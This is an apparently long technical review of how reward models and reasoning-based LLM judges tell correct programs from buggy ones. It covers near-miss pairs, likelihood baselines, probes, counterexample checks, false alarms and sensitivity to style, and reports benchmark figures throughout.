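AceCodeRM-7B scores the correct program higher in 22 of the 37 near-miss pairs, or 59%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 74%. CodeScaler-4B gets 18 right, with an interval of 33% to 64%. Both intervals include 50%, and they overlap too much to show which model is better. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take nearly 400 pairs.

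But even 37 pairs are enough to show a large drop. The upper end of AceCodeRM-7B's interval is 74%, far below its 96% on HumanEvalPack. Good results on inserted bugs don't fully carry over to these near misses.

It is also possible to judge near misses by reading. Themis-RM-32B gets 33 of 37 right, and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a scorer for maths answers, gets 30. Paul and colleagues tested more than fifty models, so some would have looked good by luck, but scores of 30 and 33 are hard to explain by luck alone. If fifty models all guessed, the best would typically get about 25 right.

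UltraRM-13B, an older general-purpose scorer, is among the worst performers, preferring the correct program in only 6 of the 37 pairs (interval 8% to 31%). A scorer that missed the bugs would get about half the pairs right, so UltraRM-13B must be responding to something that tends to accompany the wrong program. The set mixes programs written by people and by language models, and the faulty ones come from models. A preference for the way models write code would produce this pattern, although 37 pairs are too few to confirm it.

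### Familiar code, likelihood and length

High scores on HumanEvalPack could also reflect memorisation. HumanEval's exercises and solutions have been public since 2021, and many language models were probably trained on them. A scorer built on such a model might rate the original solution above an altered copy because the original was in its training data, without analysing what the alteration does.

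Muennighoff and colleagues built on HumanEval partly because many training datasets already exclude its Python exercises, but they warn that this may not be true of every model's training data. As a further precaution, Paul and colleagues removed every Themis training example whose task description shared a sequence of 13 words with a description in their own benchmark or in several others, including RewardBench. This check doesn't cover the data the underlying Qwen3 models were trained on earlier, or the training data of the other scorers in the table.

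A useful baseline is to ignore correctness and pick the program that a language model finds more probable. Lambert and colleagues came close to this in an experiment with 14 chat models trained by direct preference optimization, or DPO. This method trains a model directly on preference pairs, and the result can also serve as a scorer. Its reward depends on how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under a reference model, usually the version before that training:

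reward = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that is the same for every answer to the task

Here π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of answer y to task x, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β is a constant. Lambert and colleagues then dropped the reference model and ranked answers by π(y | x) alone.

Scores on safety questions fell by 10 to 49 points. On the reasoning section, which contains the code pairs, 11 of the 14 models improved and none lost more than 1.6 points. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which had scored about 90% there, gained 3.9 points. Code counts for half of the section, so the model's new score of about 94% means it got at least 88% on the code pairs, even if it got every maths pair right.

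Probability alone can therefore do very well on these one-bug pairs. It is not a completely neutral baseline, because the chat models had already been trained on preferences, but it suggests that scoring well on HumanEvalPack depends partly on spotting tokens that look out of place. Such tokens can be a real sign of a bug, and programmers notice odd-looking code too. This cue fails when the buggy version is the more usual way to write the line.

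The same baseline does poorly when the wrong program is a separate attempt at the task. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on one correct program and three incorrect ones per task. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token was right on 21% to 37% of HumanEval tasks and on only 5% to 6% of tasks from BigCodeBench, a harder collection that uses common software libraries.

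The correct programs were the reference solutions, and the incorrect ones came from other language models. A result of 5% means that the incorrect program systematically gets the higher probability, most likely because code by other models is more predictable to a model. On HumanEvalPack, both programs in a pair share nearly all their text, so this bias mostly cancels and the unusual token stands out. High accuracy on one-bug pairs is therefore weak evidence of how well a scorer compares programs with different authors.

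Length is a less likely explanation. Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that the preferred answer is about as long as the rejected one, or shorter, so a scorer that simply favoured longer answers would do badly. Favouring shorter code wouldn't consistently avoid inserted bugs either, because they can shorten a program by omitting logic or lengthen it by adding harmful logic. Lambert and colleagues note that a full account of length bias would need more detailed statistical tests.

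Comparing a correct program with a buggy one for the same task completely removes task difficulty as a shortcut. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a language model's internal state at the end of a task description to predict whether the model would solve the task, before it had written any code. On 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, this method reached an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for the length of the description alone.

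No program existed yet, so none of this came from finding a bug. A scorer could likewise reach a high AUC across many tasks by giving low scores to all programs for hard tasks, but that would not help it pick the correct program from a pair written for the same task.

### Training and testing on the same kinds of pairs

Themis-RM may lead because its training data resembles the test pairs. That data includes commits that Paul and colleagues collected with the same procedure as the benchmark's, near misses from CodeScaler's data, and RunBugRun's training set. If so, its advantage would not extend to bugs from other sources.

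Comparing it with Skywork-V2-8B makes this easier to check. Both scorers have eight billion parameters and started from Qwen3 models, but Skywork-V2-8B was trained on general preferences. The table shows how many pairs each gets right.

| Source | Pairs | Skywork-V2-8B | Themis-RM-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalPack | 628 | 621 | 619 | −2 |
| MDEval | 134 | 127 | 126 | −1 |
| DebugEval | 724 | 706 | 704 | −2 |
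| Contest repairs | 2,430 | 2,062 | 2,175 | +113 |
| Repair commits | 825 | 639 | 737 | +98 |
| Near misses | 37 | 14 | 23 | +9 |
| All | 4,778 | 4,169 | 4,384 | +215 |

All of Themis-RM-8B's lead over Skywork-V2-8B comes from the three sources with matching training data. On the other three, it is level or slightly behind, though both models score so close to 100% that neither has much room to improve.

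The training and test commits come from different projects. Training commits date from before March 2019 and test commits from June 2019 or later, so Themis-RM is unlikely to have memorized the answers. But both sets went through the same filters, and a language model wrote their task descriptions under the same instructions. A scorer could learn features that the later version tends to have in pairs made this way, such as an extra check for a missing value.

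Themis-RM-0.6B, one of the smallest scorers, has probably learned something specific to commits. It gets 78.8% on repair commits, eight points more than the Skywork scorer of the same size and nearly as much as the best scorer from outside the Themis family, a model with 70 billion weights. But it does worse than the small Skywork scorer on HumanEvalPack (90.6% against 94.0%) and much worse on DebugEval (76.8% against 92.1%), and the two are level at 73% on contest repairs.

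Training on the same kind of data greatly improves accuracy for someone who wants to score contest programs or changes to a software project. But Themis-RM-32B scored 94.3% on pairs that were mostly of kinds found in its training data. For bugs from a new source, a more cautious guide is the accuracy of scorers without matching training data, which on contest repairs is about 85% for a good scorer with eight billion weights.

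### From one-bug pairs to separate attempts

In practice, a scorer usually has to compare programs that a model wrote independently, not a program and a copy of it with a bug inserted. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) tests whether skill at one kind of comparison transfers to the other, using a simple scorer called a linear probe.

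A probe leaves the language model unchanged and reads its internal state, a list of numbers, as the model processes a program. In the version that worked best on BigCodeBench, Ribeiro and colleagues averaged this list over the tokens of each program. They then took the mean over all correct programs and subtracted the mean over all incorrect ones:

v = mean state of correct programs − mean state of incorrect programs

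The result is a direction v along which correct and incorrect programs differ. A new program with internal state h gets the score h · v / |v|, which is higher the further h lies in that direction. The final layer of AceCodeRM also turns an internal state into one number by a weighted sum, but Zeng and colleagues trained the rest of the network as well.

To isolate the effect of a bug, Ribeiro and colleagues automatically generated pairs of programs that differed by one bug. They applied twenty kinds of small edit to the reference solutions, such as replacing `+` with `-`, changing `==` to `!=`, or deleting a statement. They kept only the edited programs that failed the tests, which left 27,928 buggy versions of BigCodeBench solutions. In some experiments they also added rewritten versions of the buggy programs that failed in the same way, so that the probe couldn't rely on variable names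 or length.

On BigCodeBench, a probe fitted to these pairs distinguished the correct program from the buggy one in new one-bug pairs with high accuracy, but it did not transfer to choosing the correct program among four separate candidates. Removing the irrelevant differences between programs did not produce a better probe for this task, even though it should have given a cleaner signal of correctness.

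This may be because the probe learned what damaged code looks like. An arbitrary edit to a coherent program often leaves a trace, such as a variable that the code sets but never uses. But a model's own wrong attempt may be a coherent program that solves a slightly different problem. That program has no such trace, so a scorer has to compare it with the task to find the bug.

Probes trained on separate attempts were also less accurate on a benchmark they hadn't been trained on. A probe trained on BigCodeBench programs chose the correct program out of four for 71% to 77% of other BigCodeBench tasks, depending on the language model. Training the probe on MBPP+, a set of beginners' exercises, made it much less accurate on BigCodeBench. For Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 36.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

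Scorers whose whole network is trained can learn more than a probe can, and their results on contest repairs show they transfer to some extent. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat accuracy on one-bug pairs as a general measure of bug detection.

### Judges that score one program at a time

Paul and colleagues also tested generative models, which produce their assessment as text. Each one saw a single program and gave it a score, without seeing the other program in the pair or a reference solution. The pairwise accuracies, in percent, were much lower than those of good scorers:

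| Generative model | HumanEvalPack | Contest repairs | Repair commits | All correctness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM | 96.3 | 78.0 | 56.6 | 79.3 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | 87.1 | 53.4 | 27.8 | 56.8 |
| LMUnit-72B | 84.2 | 24.3 | 11.6 | 39.1 |

R3-Qwen3-14B reasons in writing before it gives a score, but it still does far worse than Skywork-V2-0.6B, which gets 78.5% with a small fraction of the weights. Paul and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how coarse written scores are. A model that rates programs from 1 to 5 will often give both programs in a pair the same number, whereas a scorer like Skywork-V2-0.6B outputs a decimal number, so exact ties almost never happen.

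The low figures make sense only if a tie counts as a failure. Without ties, LMUnit-72B's 11.6% on repair commits would mean that it scored the worse program higher in 88% of pairs. To do that, it would have to detect the difference almost every time and then rank the two programs in the wrong order.

If a model ties on a fraction t of the pairs and is right on a fraction a of the rest, its accuracy is (1 − t) × a. A model that ties on 60% of pairs and is right on 80% of the rest has an accuracy of 32%. Breaking the ties at random would raise this to 62% without making the model any better at telling correct programs from buggy ones.

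Ties also occur because a model misses the bug, not only because of its output format. On HumanEvalPack, LMUnit-72B gives the correct program a strictly higher score in 84% of pairs, so its scale is fine enough to separate the programs when it detects the bug. When it doesn't, both programs look correct and get the same score. A scorer that misses the bug may still give slightly different scores, such as 2.10 and 2.08, and the benchmark gives it full credit if the correct program's score is higher.

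That credit is fair for ranking, but a gap of 0.02 would rarely be enough to decide whether to accept a single program. A generative model can also give finer scores if the developer uses the probabilities of its possible answers instead of the answer itself, as Shum and colleagues do with YES and NO. The poor results in the table therefore apply to generative models that rate one program at a time. They don't show how well a judge can find a bug when it is given both programs or has been trained to reason about code.

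## Judges that reason about the code before deciding

A judge that writes out its reasoning before its verdict can work through what a program does on a particular input and check the result against what the task requires. Given two contest programs, one of them correct, the strongest judges of 2025 picked the correct one about 80% of the time. Newer models miss few of the bugs in code-review benchmarks and more often err by rejecting correct code.

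### Tracing the counting function

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A scorer has to detect a bug in a single pass over the task and the program. A judge generates more tokens and reads them as it continues, so it can write down the value of `count` after one step and start the next step from there.

Take the `>` version of the counting function. The words "at least k" suggest trying a list that contains k itself, such as [3, 5, 8] with k = 5. The trace is short:

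| Element | `x > k` | `count` | At least 5? | Right count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | false | 0 | no | 0 |
| 5 | false | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 8 | true | 1 | yes | 2 |

The last row gives the judge a *counterexample*, an input on which the program produces the wrong answer. A counterexample supports a verdict much better than a general impression of the code does.

The judge can go wrong at each stage. If it traces a list that doesn't contain k, it will miss the bug even if the trace is careful. If it traces [3, 5, 8] with k = 5, it may still write that 5 > 5 is true, because the task says to count 5. And if it misreads the task as "greater than k", it will report a bug in the correct version.

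### Long loops and hidden definitions

One wrong step can make a whole trace wrong. If a judge gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 10-step trace without error 99% of the time, but a 1,000-step trace only 37% of the time. Long traces also use many tokens. At ten tokens per step, 16,000 tokens cover 1,600 steps, while a contest program may run for millions of steps.

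A judge can use a general argument instead of a trace. In the `>` version, `count` always equals the number of elements so far that are greater than k, however long the list is. That one sentence is enough to expose the bug. But such an argument may be wrong, and it can be hard to find for a loop that updates several variables at once.

The result can also depend on state that the visible code doesn't show. In Python, `numbers` might be a generator, which yields its elements only once. If earlier code has already gone through it, even the correct counting function returns 0. A judge that reads only the function can't tell whether that has happened.

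Names can mislead in a similar way. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Two patches (proposed code changes) aim to print the last two digits of years before 1000:

```python
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]   # patch 1
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)      # patch 2
```

A judge reasoning freely traced Python's built-in `format`, with which both patches give "76" for the year 476, and concluded that the patches were equivalent. But the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date instead of a number, so patch 1 crashes. Running the code would have used the file's version automatically.

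### Comparing two programs

Judges that rated one program at a time did badly in the previous section, and ties seemed to explain much of it. In *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked open models to score contest programs from 1 to 5, and about half of the pairs got equal scores. Qwen3-32B scored the correct program higher in 39% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher in 11%, and tied in 49%. Breaking its ties at random would give an accuracy of 64%. When the same model saw both programs together and had to choose, it was right 75% of the time, so seeing both programs improved accuracy by about 11 points beyond the gain from removing ties.

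The benchmark has 5,352 pairs. In 2,103 of them, the judge has to pick the correct solution to a contest problem, and the rest concern repairs and test cases. Language models wrote all the solutions. The correct one passes every test and the wrong one fails at least one. The judges ran nothing, and the prompt told general-purpose models to write their own solution first and compare the candidates with it. Each pair appeared in both orders. The table gives accuracy on the 2,103 pairs, in percent:

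| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 90.0 | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.6 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 79.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.1 | 89.7 | 49.3 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.5 | 78.1 | 47.8 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6 | 61.8 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B (a scorer) | 59.5 | 52.1 | 50.7 | 54.0 |

The top four models write long reasoning in which they check and revise their own steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a shorter explanation and did only a little better than guessing, as did the other judges without long reasoning. The models also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't prove that reasoning caused the gap. AceCodeRM-7B, which was right on 96% of HumanEvalPack's one-bug pairs, was close to chance on these separate attempts.

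Jiang and colleagues sorted the pairs by how many of the top judges got them right, so the pairs in the "hard" column are the ones on which those judges failed. Low scores in that column are partly a result of the sorting.

Programs by stronger models were harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90% of the pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote, but on only 73% of the pairs it had written itself. Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost the same drop, from 87% to 69%, so although Gemini may share the misunderstandings behind its own programs, that can't be the whole explanation. A stronger model's mistakes are probably subtler. Its pairs also tend to come from harder problems, because a problem yields a pair only if the same model both solved it and failed it.

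Some judges' accuracy also depended on the order of the programs, changing by up to 14 points when the correct program moved from first to second, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly stable. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score above 82%.

### Training judges on lists of programs

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained judges to find the correct program in a list, and controlled how close the wrong programs came to being right. They used 4,903 contest problems with about 25 tests each. They kept a problem only if its tests gave the right result on more than 90% of correct human submissions and more than 90% of incorrect ones. Eight open language models wrote solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and the team ran every solution to find its pass rate.

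Each list contains two to five programs by the same model, and exactly one of them passes every test. Every wrong program passes at most half of its tests in an easy list and 70% to 90% in a hard list. The prompt states that exactly one program is correct. The judge reads the task and the programs, reasons in writing, and names the program it considers correct. The test sets contain equal numbers of lists of each length, so guessing is right 32.1% of the time, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5.

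The training set has 50,000 easy lists, all written by the four weaker programmers, models with 6.7 to 9 billion weights. The judges therefore never trained on a near miss. They learned through GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The judge wrote 16 responses for each list. A response received a reward of 1 for naming the correct program, 0 for naming a wrong one, and −1 for breaking the required format. The labels came from running the programs, but the judges did not run any code.

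The test problems did not appear in training. Accuracy, in percent, for the three sizes of judge was:

| Judge | Easy lists | Easy lists by stronger programmers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 49.6 | 46.1 | 40.7 |
| 7 billion | 74.8 | 67.3 | 53.1 |
| 14 billion | 88.0 | 83.7 | 66.8 |
| Guessing | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

The largest judge's accuracy fell by only 4 points when stronger models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, wrote the programs. It fell by 21 points, to 66.8%, when the wrong programs were near misses. That is still more than twice the rate for guessing, so a judge trained only on badly wrong programs can often recognise slightly wrong ones.

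Some of the drop may come from differences in the problems and programs. The near-miss lists cover only 137 problems, compared with 456 for the first column, and their programs are shorter on average. Some labels may also be wrong, because each problem has only about 25 tests.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested whether the judges could put a whole list in order. The judge compared every pair of programs in a list, and the team ranked the programs by their number of wins. They then compared this ranking with the pass rates, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ. Without ties, its formula is

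τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs in the right order and D the number in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an uninformative one. The 14B judge's correlation was 0.60 on easy lists and 0.31 on near misses. If there were no ties, this would mean that about 80% and 65% of pairs were in the right order.

The ranking task is partly artificial for near misses, because a developer who only wants the correct program doesn't need the wrong ones ranked. Two wrong programs in a hard list might pass 76% and 84% of their tests, and the judge has to predict how many tests each will fail to put them in order. The gaps between wrong programs can be much wider in easy lists.

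Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a judge will beat a scorer. On contest repairs from RunBugRun, a 7B judge trained this way chose the repaired program in 73% of pairs, while several scorers of similar size reached 81% to 86%. The two evaluations may not have used the same pairs.

### What the training recipe contributes

Venkatkrishna and colleagues changed parts of the recipe to see which ones mattered. For the 14B judge, accuracy in percent was:

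| Training of the 14B judge | Easy lists | Stronger programmers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe, up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning | 88.0 | 83.7 | 66.8 |
| Up to 8,000 tokens | 78.4 | 69.9 | 61.7 |
| Up to 4,000 tokens | 73.2 | 65.0 | 54.6 |
| Short explanations, up to 4,000 tokens | 63.5 | 55.1 | 44.2 |
| Full length, no learning from wrong verdicts | 75.6 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Full length, fixed set of responses | 82.6 | 74.4 | 67.6 |

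For near misses, only the length of the reasoning made a large difference. Raising the reasoning limit from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens added 12 points. The judge that gave short explanations started from a different model, so its score reflects more than its style of reasoning.

Smaller judges benefited less from the extra tokens. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens raised the 7B judge's score from 65.0% to 74.8% on easy lists but left it at 53% on near misses. The 1.5B judge didn't improve on near misses either.

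The "negative examples" in this experiment are the judge's own wrong verdicts, not buggy programs. One variant trained without them, learning only from responses that named the correct program. The 14B judge then lost 12 points on easy lists but less than 2 on near misses. On near misses, the 7B judge lost 4 points and the 1.5B judge lost 7. Training also became unstable for the larger judges, and the reward levelled off or fell.

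On-policy training means the judge learns from responses it has just written, so the training data changes as the judge improves. The team compared this with DPO, the preference method from the previous section, applied to a fixed collection of right and wrong responses. At 14B, the DPO judge scored 5 points lower than the on-policy judge on easy lists and the same on near misses, and its training used about a fifth of the compute. At 1.5B, DPO failed badly, and only 43% of the judge's responses contained a readable verdict. The team didn't repeat its runs with different random seeds, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

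The choice of starting model also mattered a lot. With the full recipe, Olmo 3 7B reached 86.2% on easy lists and 67.7% on near misses. Its near-miss score is level with the 14B judge's and almost 15 points above the other 7B judge's. The scores therefore reflect the particular small models tested and don't establish a limit on what a judge can find by reading.

### Asking for a counterexample

A judge choosing from a list can use the other programs as clues, but a reviewer often has only one program. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested judges on single programs, with bugs much like the one in the counting function. They took the reference solutions to MBPP, a set of 974 short Python exercises, and changed each in one place at a time by swapping a comparison or operator, shifting a constant or range by one, or dropping a condition. They kept only the 7,358 changed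 copies, or *mutants*, that failed a hidden test the original passed.

The held-out test set contained 337 mutants and 337 correct programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a coding model with three billion weights, flagged 62% of the mutants as buggy and accepted 71% of the correct programs. After fine-tuning on 1,059 examples, it flagged 66% of the mutants and accepted 80% of the correct programs.

The judge had to support each BUGGY verdict with a counterexample. In one exercise, the function must return the nth term of an arithmetic progression. The reference computes `a + (n - 1) * d`, and the mutant computes `a + (n - 2) * d`. The judge can offer the call `tn_ap(1, 5, 2)`, for which the reference correctly returns 9, the fifth term of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, and the mutant returns 7.

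A computer can confirm a counterexample by running both functions on it once, so nobody has to trust the judge's reasoning. A correct program has no counterexample, so the check removes every false alarm. It also discards correct verdicts when the judge's counterexample doesn't work. Before fine-tuning, the model flagged 62% of the mutants, but only 61% of its counterexamples for buggy programs worked, so it would have had a confirmed counterexample for roughly 38% of the mutants. After fine-tuning, the figure would be about half.

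The check also needs a source of correct answers. Bottman and Oblomkov had reference solutions, which developers usually lack. Without one, a developer can still easily confirm that a program crashes, but someone has to work out the correct output before calling the program's output wrong. The check can't confirm a verdict of CORRECT.

They then trained the fine-tuned judge by reinforcement learning. The reward paid 0.3 for any CORRECT verdict, even on a mutant, to imitate bugs that tests miss. It paid a different amount for a working counterexample, which they varied between runs:

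| Reward for a working counterexample | Mutants flagged | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.817 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 93% | 45% |

At the lowest reward, the judge stopped flagging anything. At the highest, it flagged nearly every mutant but also more than half of the correct programs, even though it was never rewarded for a false alarm. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to spillover, where an update that makes BUGGY more likely on a mutant also makes it more likely on correct programs. Each row is a single run, but the last row shows why a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

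### Reading a whole repository

Ugare and Chandra tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, on real software projects. The model worked as an agent that could search and read files but not run the project's code or tests. It could run small separate scripts to check how Python behaves, so the method is not strictly execution-free.

The agent had to decide whether two patches for the same bug would produce the same test results. The 170 pairs were deliberately difficult, and in many of them the two patches looked alike but only one worked. The agent reasoned freely in one condition, and in the other it had to fill in a template, stating what each patch changes, tracing each test under both patches, and giving a counterexample if the results differed. In the Django example, the template led the agent to look up the definition of `format`.

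| | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the patches differ | 78.6% | 82.9% |
| Correct when they are equivalent | 78.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct overall | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Average number of steps | 10 | 28 |

These percentages imply 70 pairs that differ and 100 that are equivalent. With the template, the agent found only three more real differences but raised fifteen fewer false alarms. Having to trace each test seems to have mostly helped the agent rule out differences that don't affect the result.

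In a second experiment, the agent compared 200 patches written by a coding agent with the correct patch for each bug. Half of the 200 were correct. Opus 4.5 was right 93.0% of the time with the template, 87.0% with free exploration, and 86.0% from a single prompt without opening any files. Its remaining errors with the template came from assuming what a function did without tracing it, guessing a library's behaviour from its function names, or noticing a real difference and wrongly dismissing it.

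The agent could read both a correct solution and the tests, so the 93% doesn't measure how accurate a judge is when it has only the task. DeskCheck, a method in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026), requires less information. A coding agent infers inputs from the bug report and simulates its patch on them, which it can do even when there is no test to run.

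### Rejecting correct code

False alarms are a persistent weakness of judges. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that language models often rejected programs that met their requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorted the reasons models gave for such rejections. Some rejections were based on a requirement that didn't exist, slow code when the task set no speed limit, or rounding errors that didn't matter. Others were based on a supposed off-by-one error, such as `<` in place of `<=`, in correct code. Checking boundaries lets a judge find the `>` bug, but it can also produce a false alarm on the correct version.

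More recent models do better. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six models on benchmarks with audited labels:

| What the model had to give | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| Verdict and explanation | 14.0% | not given here |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 16.0% | 0.8% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix produced more false alarms and hardly any extra detections, possibly because a request for a fix implies that something needs fixing. This result is consistent with the benefit of long reasoning, since justifying a verdict is a different task from working through examples to reach one. The 1% of faulty programs accepted is not comparable with the results on near misses, because the faulty programs in these benchmarks may be much easier to recognise.

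On 2,082 pairs of verdicts on correct programs, the models' rejection rates were only 3.7% when they gave a verdict alone and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* concludes that many of the other rejected programs were defective, so some apparent false alarms were bugs that the audited labels had missed. On the original labels, the six models rejected supposedly correct programs about a third as often as the models in the earlier study that the paper replicates.

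When most programs are correct, even a modest false-alarm rate can make many of a judge's alarms false. Suppose 100 programs in 1,000 are faulty. A judge that accepts 1% of faulty programs and rejects 10.6% of correct ones would flag 99 faulty programs and about 95 correct ones, so about half of its alarms would be real. If it rejected 3.7% of correct programs instead, three quarters would be real. The 3B coder, before fine-tuning, would flag 62 faulty programs and 261 correct ones, so fewer than one in five of its alarms would be real.

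## Style, comments and other misleading cues

A scorer's output can change after edits that don't affect what the program does, such as renaming a variable, reformatting the code or adding a comment. It can also barely change after an edit that does affect behaviour, such as replacing `>=` with `>`. Each failure makes the other worse. For example, if a scorer gives the correct counting function 2.1 and the `>` version 1.9, and a neat comment adds 0.3 to any program's score, then the `>` version with a comment scores 2.2 and ranks above the correct version without one. The comment wouldn't have changed the ranking if the bug had lowered the score by a full point.

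*RM-Bench* gives a real example, in prose rather than code. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a vague closing clause to the false sentence raised the score by 0.19.

To show that a scorer relies on a surface cue, an experiment has to change the cue and keep the code's behaviour the same. Low accuracy on difficult pairs isn't enough evidence, because the scorer may simply have missed the bugs.

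### Plain correct answers against polished wrong ones

The code part of *RM-Bench* uses HumanEvalPack's tasks but not its inserted bugs. GPT-4o answered each task several times, and unit tests showed which answers were correct. Only 228 of the 984 prompts produced both a correct and an incorrect answer, and for each of these the benchmark keeps one correct and one incorrect answer.

GPT-4o's answers were detailed and used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists. It then rewrote every answer in two plainer styles, one with the same detail but no formatting and one short summary. Three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one give nine comparisons per task:

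- **Easy**: the correct answer has the richer style (three comparisons).
- **Normal**: both answers have the same style (three comparisons).
- **Hard**: the wrong answer has the richer style (three comparisons).

A scorer that responded only to rich style would get 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones, while one that responded only to correctness would get the same percentage on all three. The drop in accuracy from easy to hard therefore measures reliance on style. The average over all nine comparisons can hide this reliance, because a scorer that responded only to style would average 50%, the same as random guessing.

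The 2024 results on code, in percent, include some striking cases:

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.0 | 60.5 | 48.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B scorer, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 83.9 | 50.6 | 15.5 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B DPO model, trained on HH-RLHF preferences | 46.5 | 53.2 | 57.3 |

The third scorer averaged exactly 50%, but its choices were far from random. The fourth leaned slightly towards plainer answers. None of the models tested got more than 60.5% of the normal comparisons right, so they could hardly find the errors, and for many of them style decided most of the other comparisons. The difference in style wasn't large. The richest correct code answers were only about a third longer than the summaries, whereas in the chat part they were ten times as long.

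One possible remedy is to have the model score correctness and verbosity separately, as Nemotron-340B-Reward does. On code, though, its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

Newer scorers do much better. Zhu and colleagues tested three of the scorers from earlier sections. The first column below covers all nine comparisons on code. The other columns average over chat, maths, code and safety, because the paper doesn't give separate easy and hard figures for code.

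| Scorer | Code | Easy, all subjects | Normal, all subjects | Hard, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler-8B | 76.9 | 92.5 | 87.9 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 73.6 | 91.8 | 85.5 | 67.0 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 66.9 | 79.9 | 74.4 | 62.2 |

Skywork-V2-8B's accuracy falls by 25 points from easy to hard, so it still relies on style, though less than the 2024 Skywork scorer, which fell by 42 points. AceCodeRM-7B has the smallest fall, 18 points, so style affects it less, but it also has the lowest accuracy and misses more errors than Skywork-V2-8B.

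The code column shows only lower accuracy. Skywork-V2-8B picked the correct program in 98.9% of HumanEvalPack's one-bug pairs, against 73.6% here on tasks from the same collection. Some of that drop may come from style, but the wrong programs here are also separate attempts at the task instead of edited copies of the correct program. Reasoning before judging doesn't remove the difficulty. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter judge that got 71% on the same code comparisons with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

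Because CodeScaler started as a Skywork-V2 scorer, comparing the two shows what its training on code changed. On hard comparisons, accuracy rose by 7.0 points for the version with 1.7 billion weights and by 4.8 points for the 4B and 8B versions. On easy comparisons, it changed by about a point or less. The training therefore helped most where style favors the wrong answer. On code alone, the 8B version had a smaller gain of 3.3 points, or about eight of 228 tasks, which could be partly luck.

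A developer can remove some of these cues by extracting the code and discarding the surrounding explanation, as Zhu and colleagues do before scoring the code during training. The program's comments, names and length remain.

### Long programs that score too high

Zhu and colleagues also looked for patterns in CodeScaler's mistakes. They examined groups of programs that a policy had written for the same problem during training, using test results to identify the correct ones. In 347 groups, the program with the highest score was wrong. These programs were 28% longer than the correct programs that scored highest in other groups, and they contained 37% more algorithmic keywords. In another 166 groups, the program with the lowest score was correct. The policy's full responses containing these programs were half as long as those containing low-scoring wrong programs.

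In one pair, the task is to find the fewest swaps of neighbouring balls that move all the black balls to the right and all the white ones to the left. The correct program scans from the left and, for each white ball, adds the number of black balls already seen. The wrong program scans from the right, so it counts the swaps needed to move the black balls to the left instead. For a black ball followed by a white one, the right answer is 1 and the wrong program returns 0. CodeScaler gave the correct program a score of 3.97 and the wrong one 7.53. The wrong program is more than twice as long and has a comment on almost every step.

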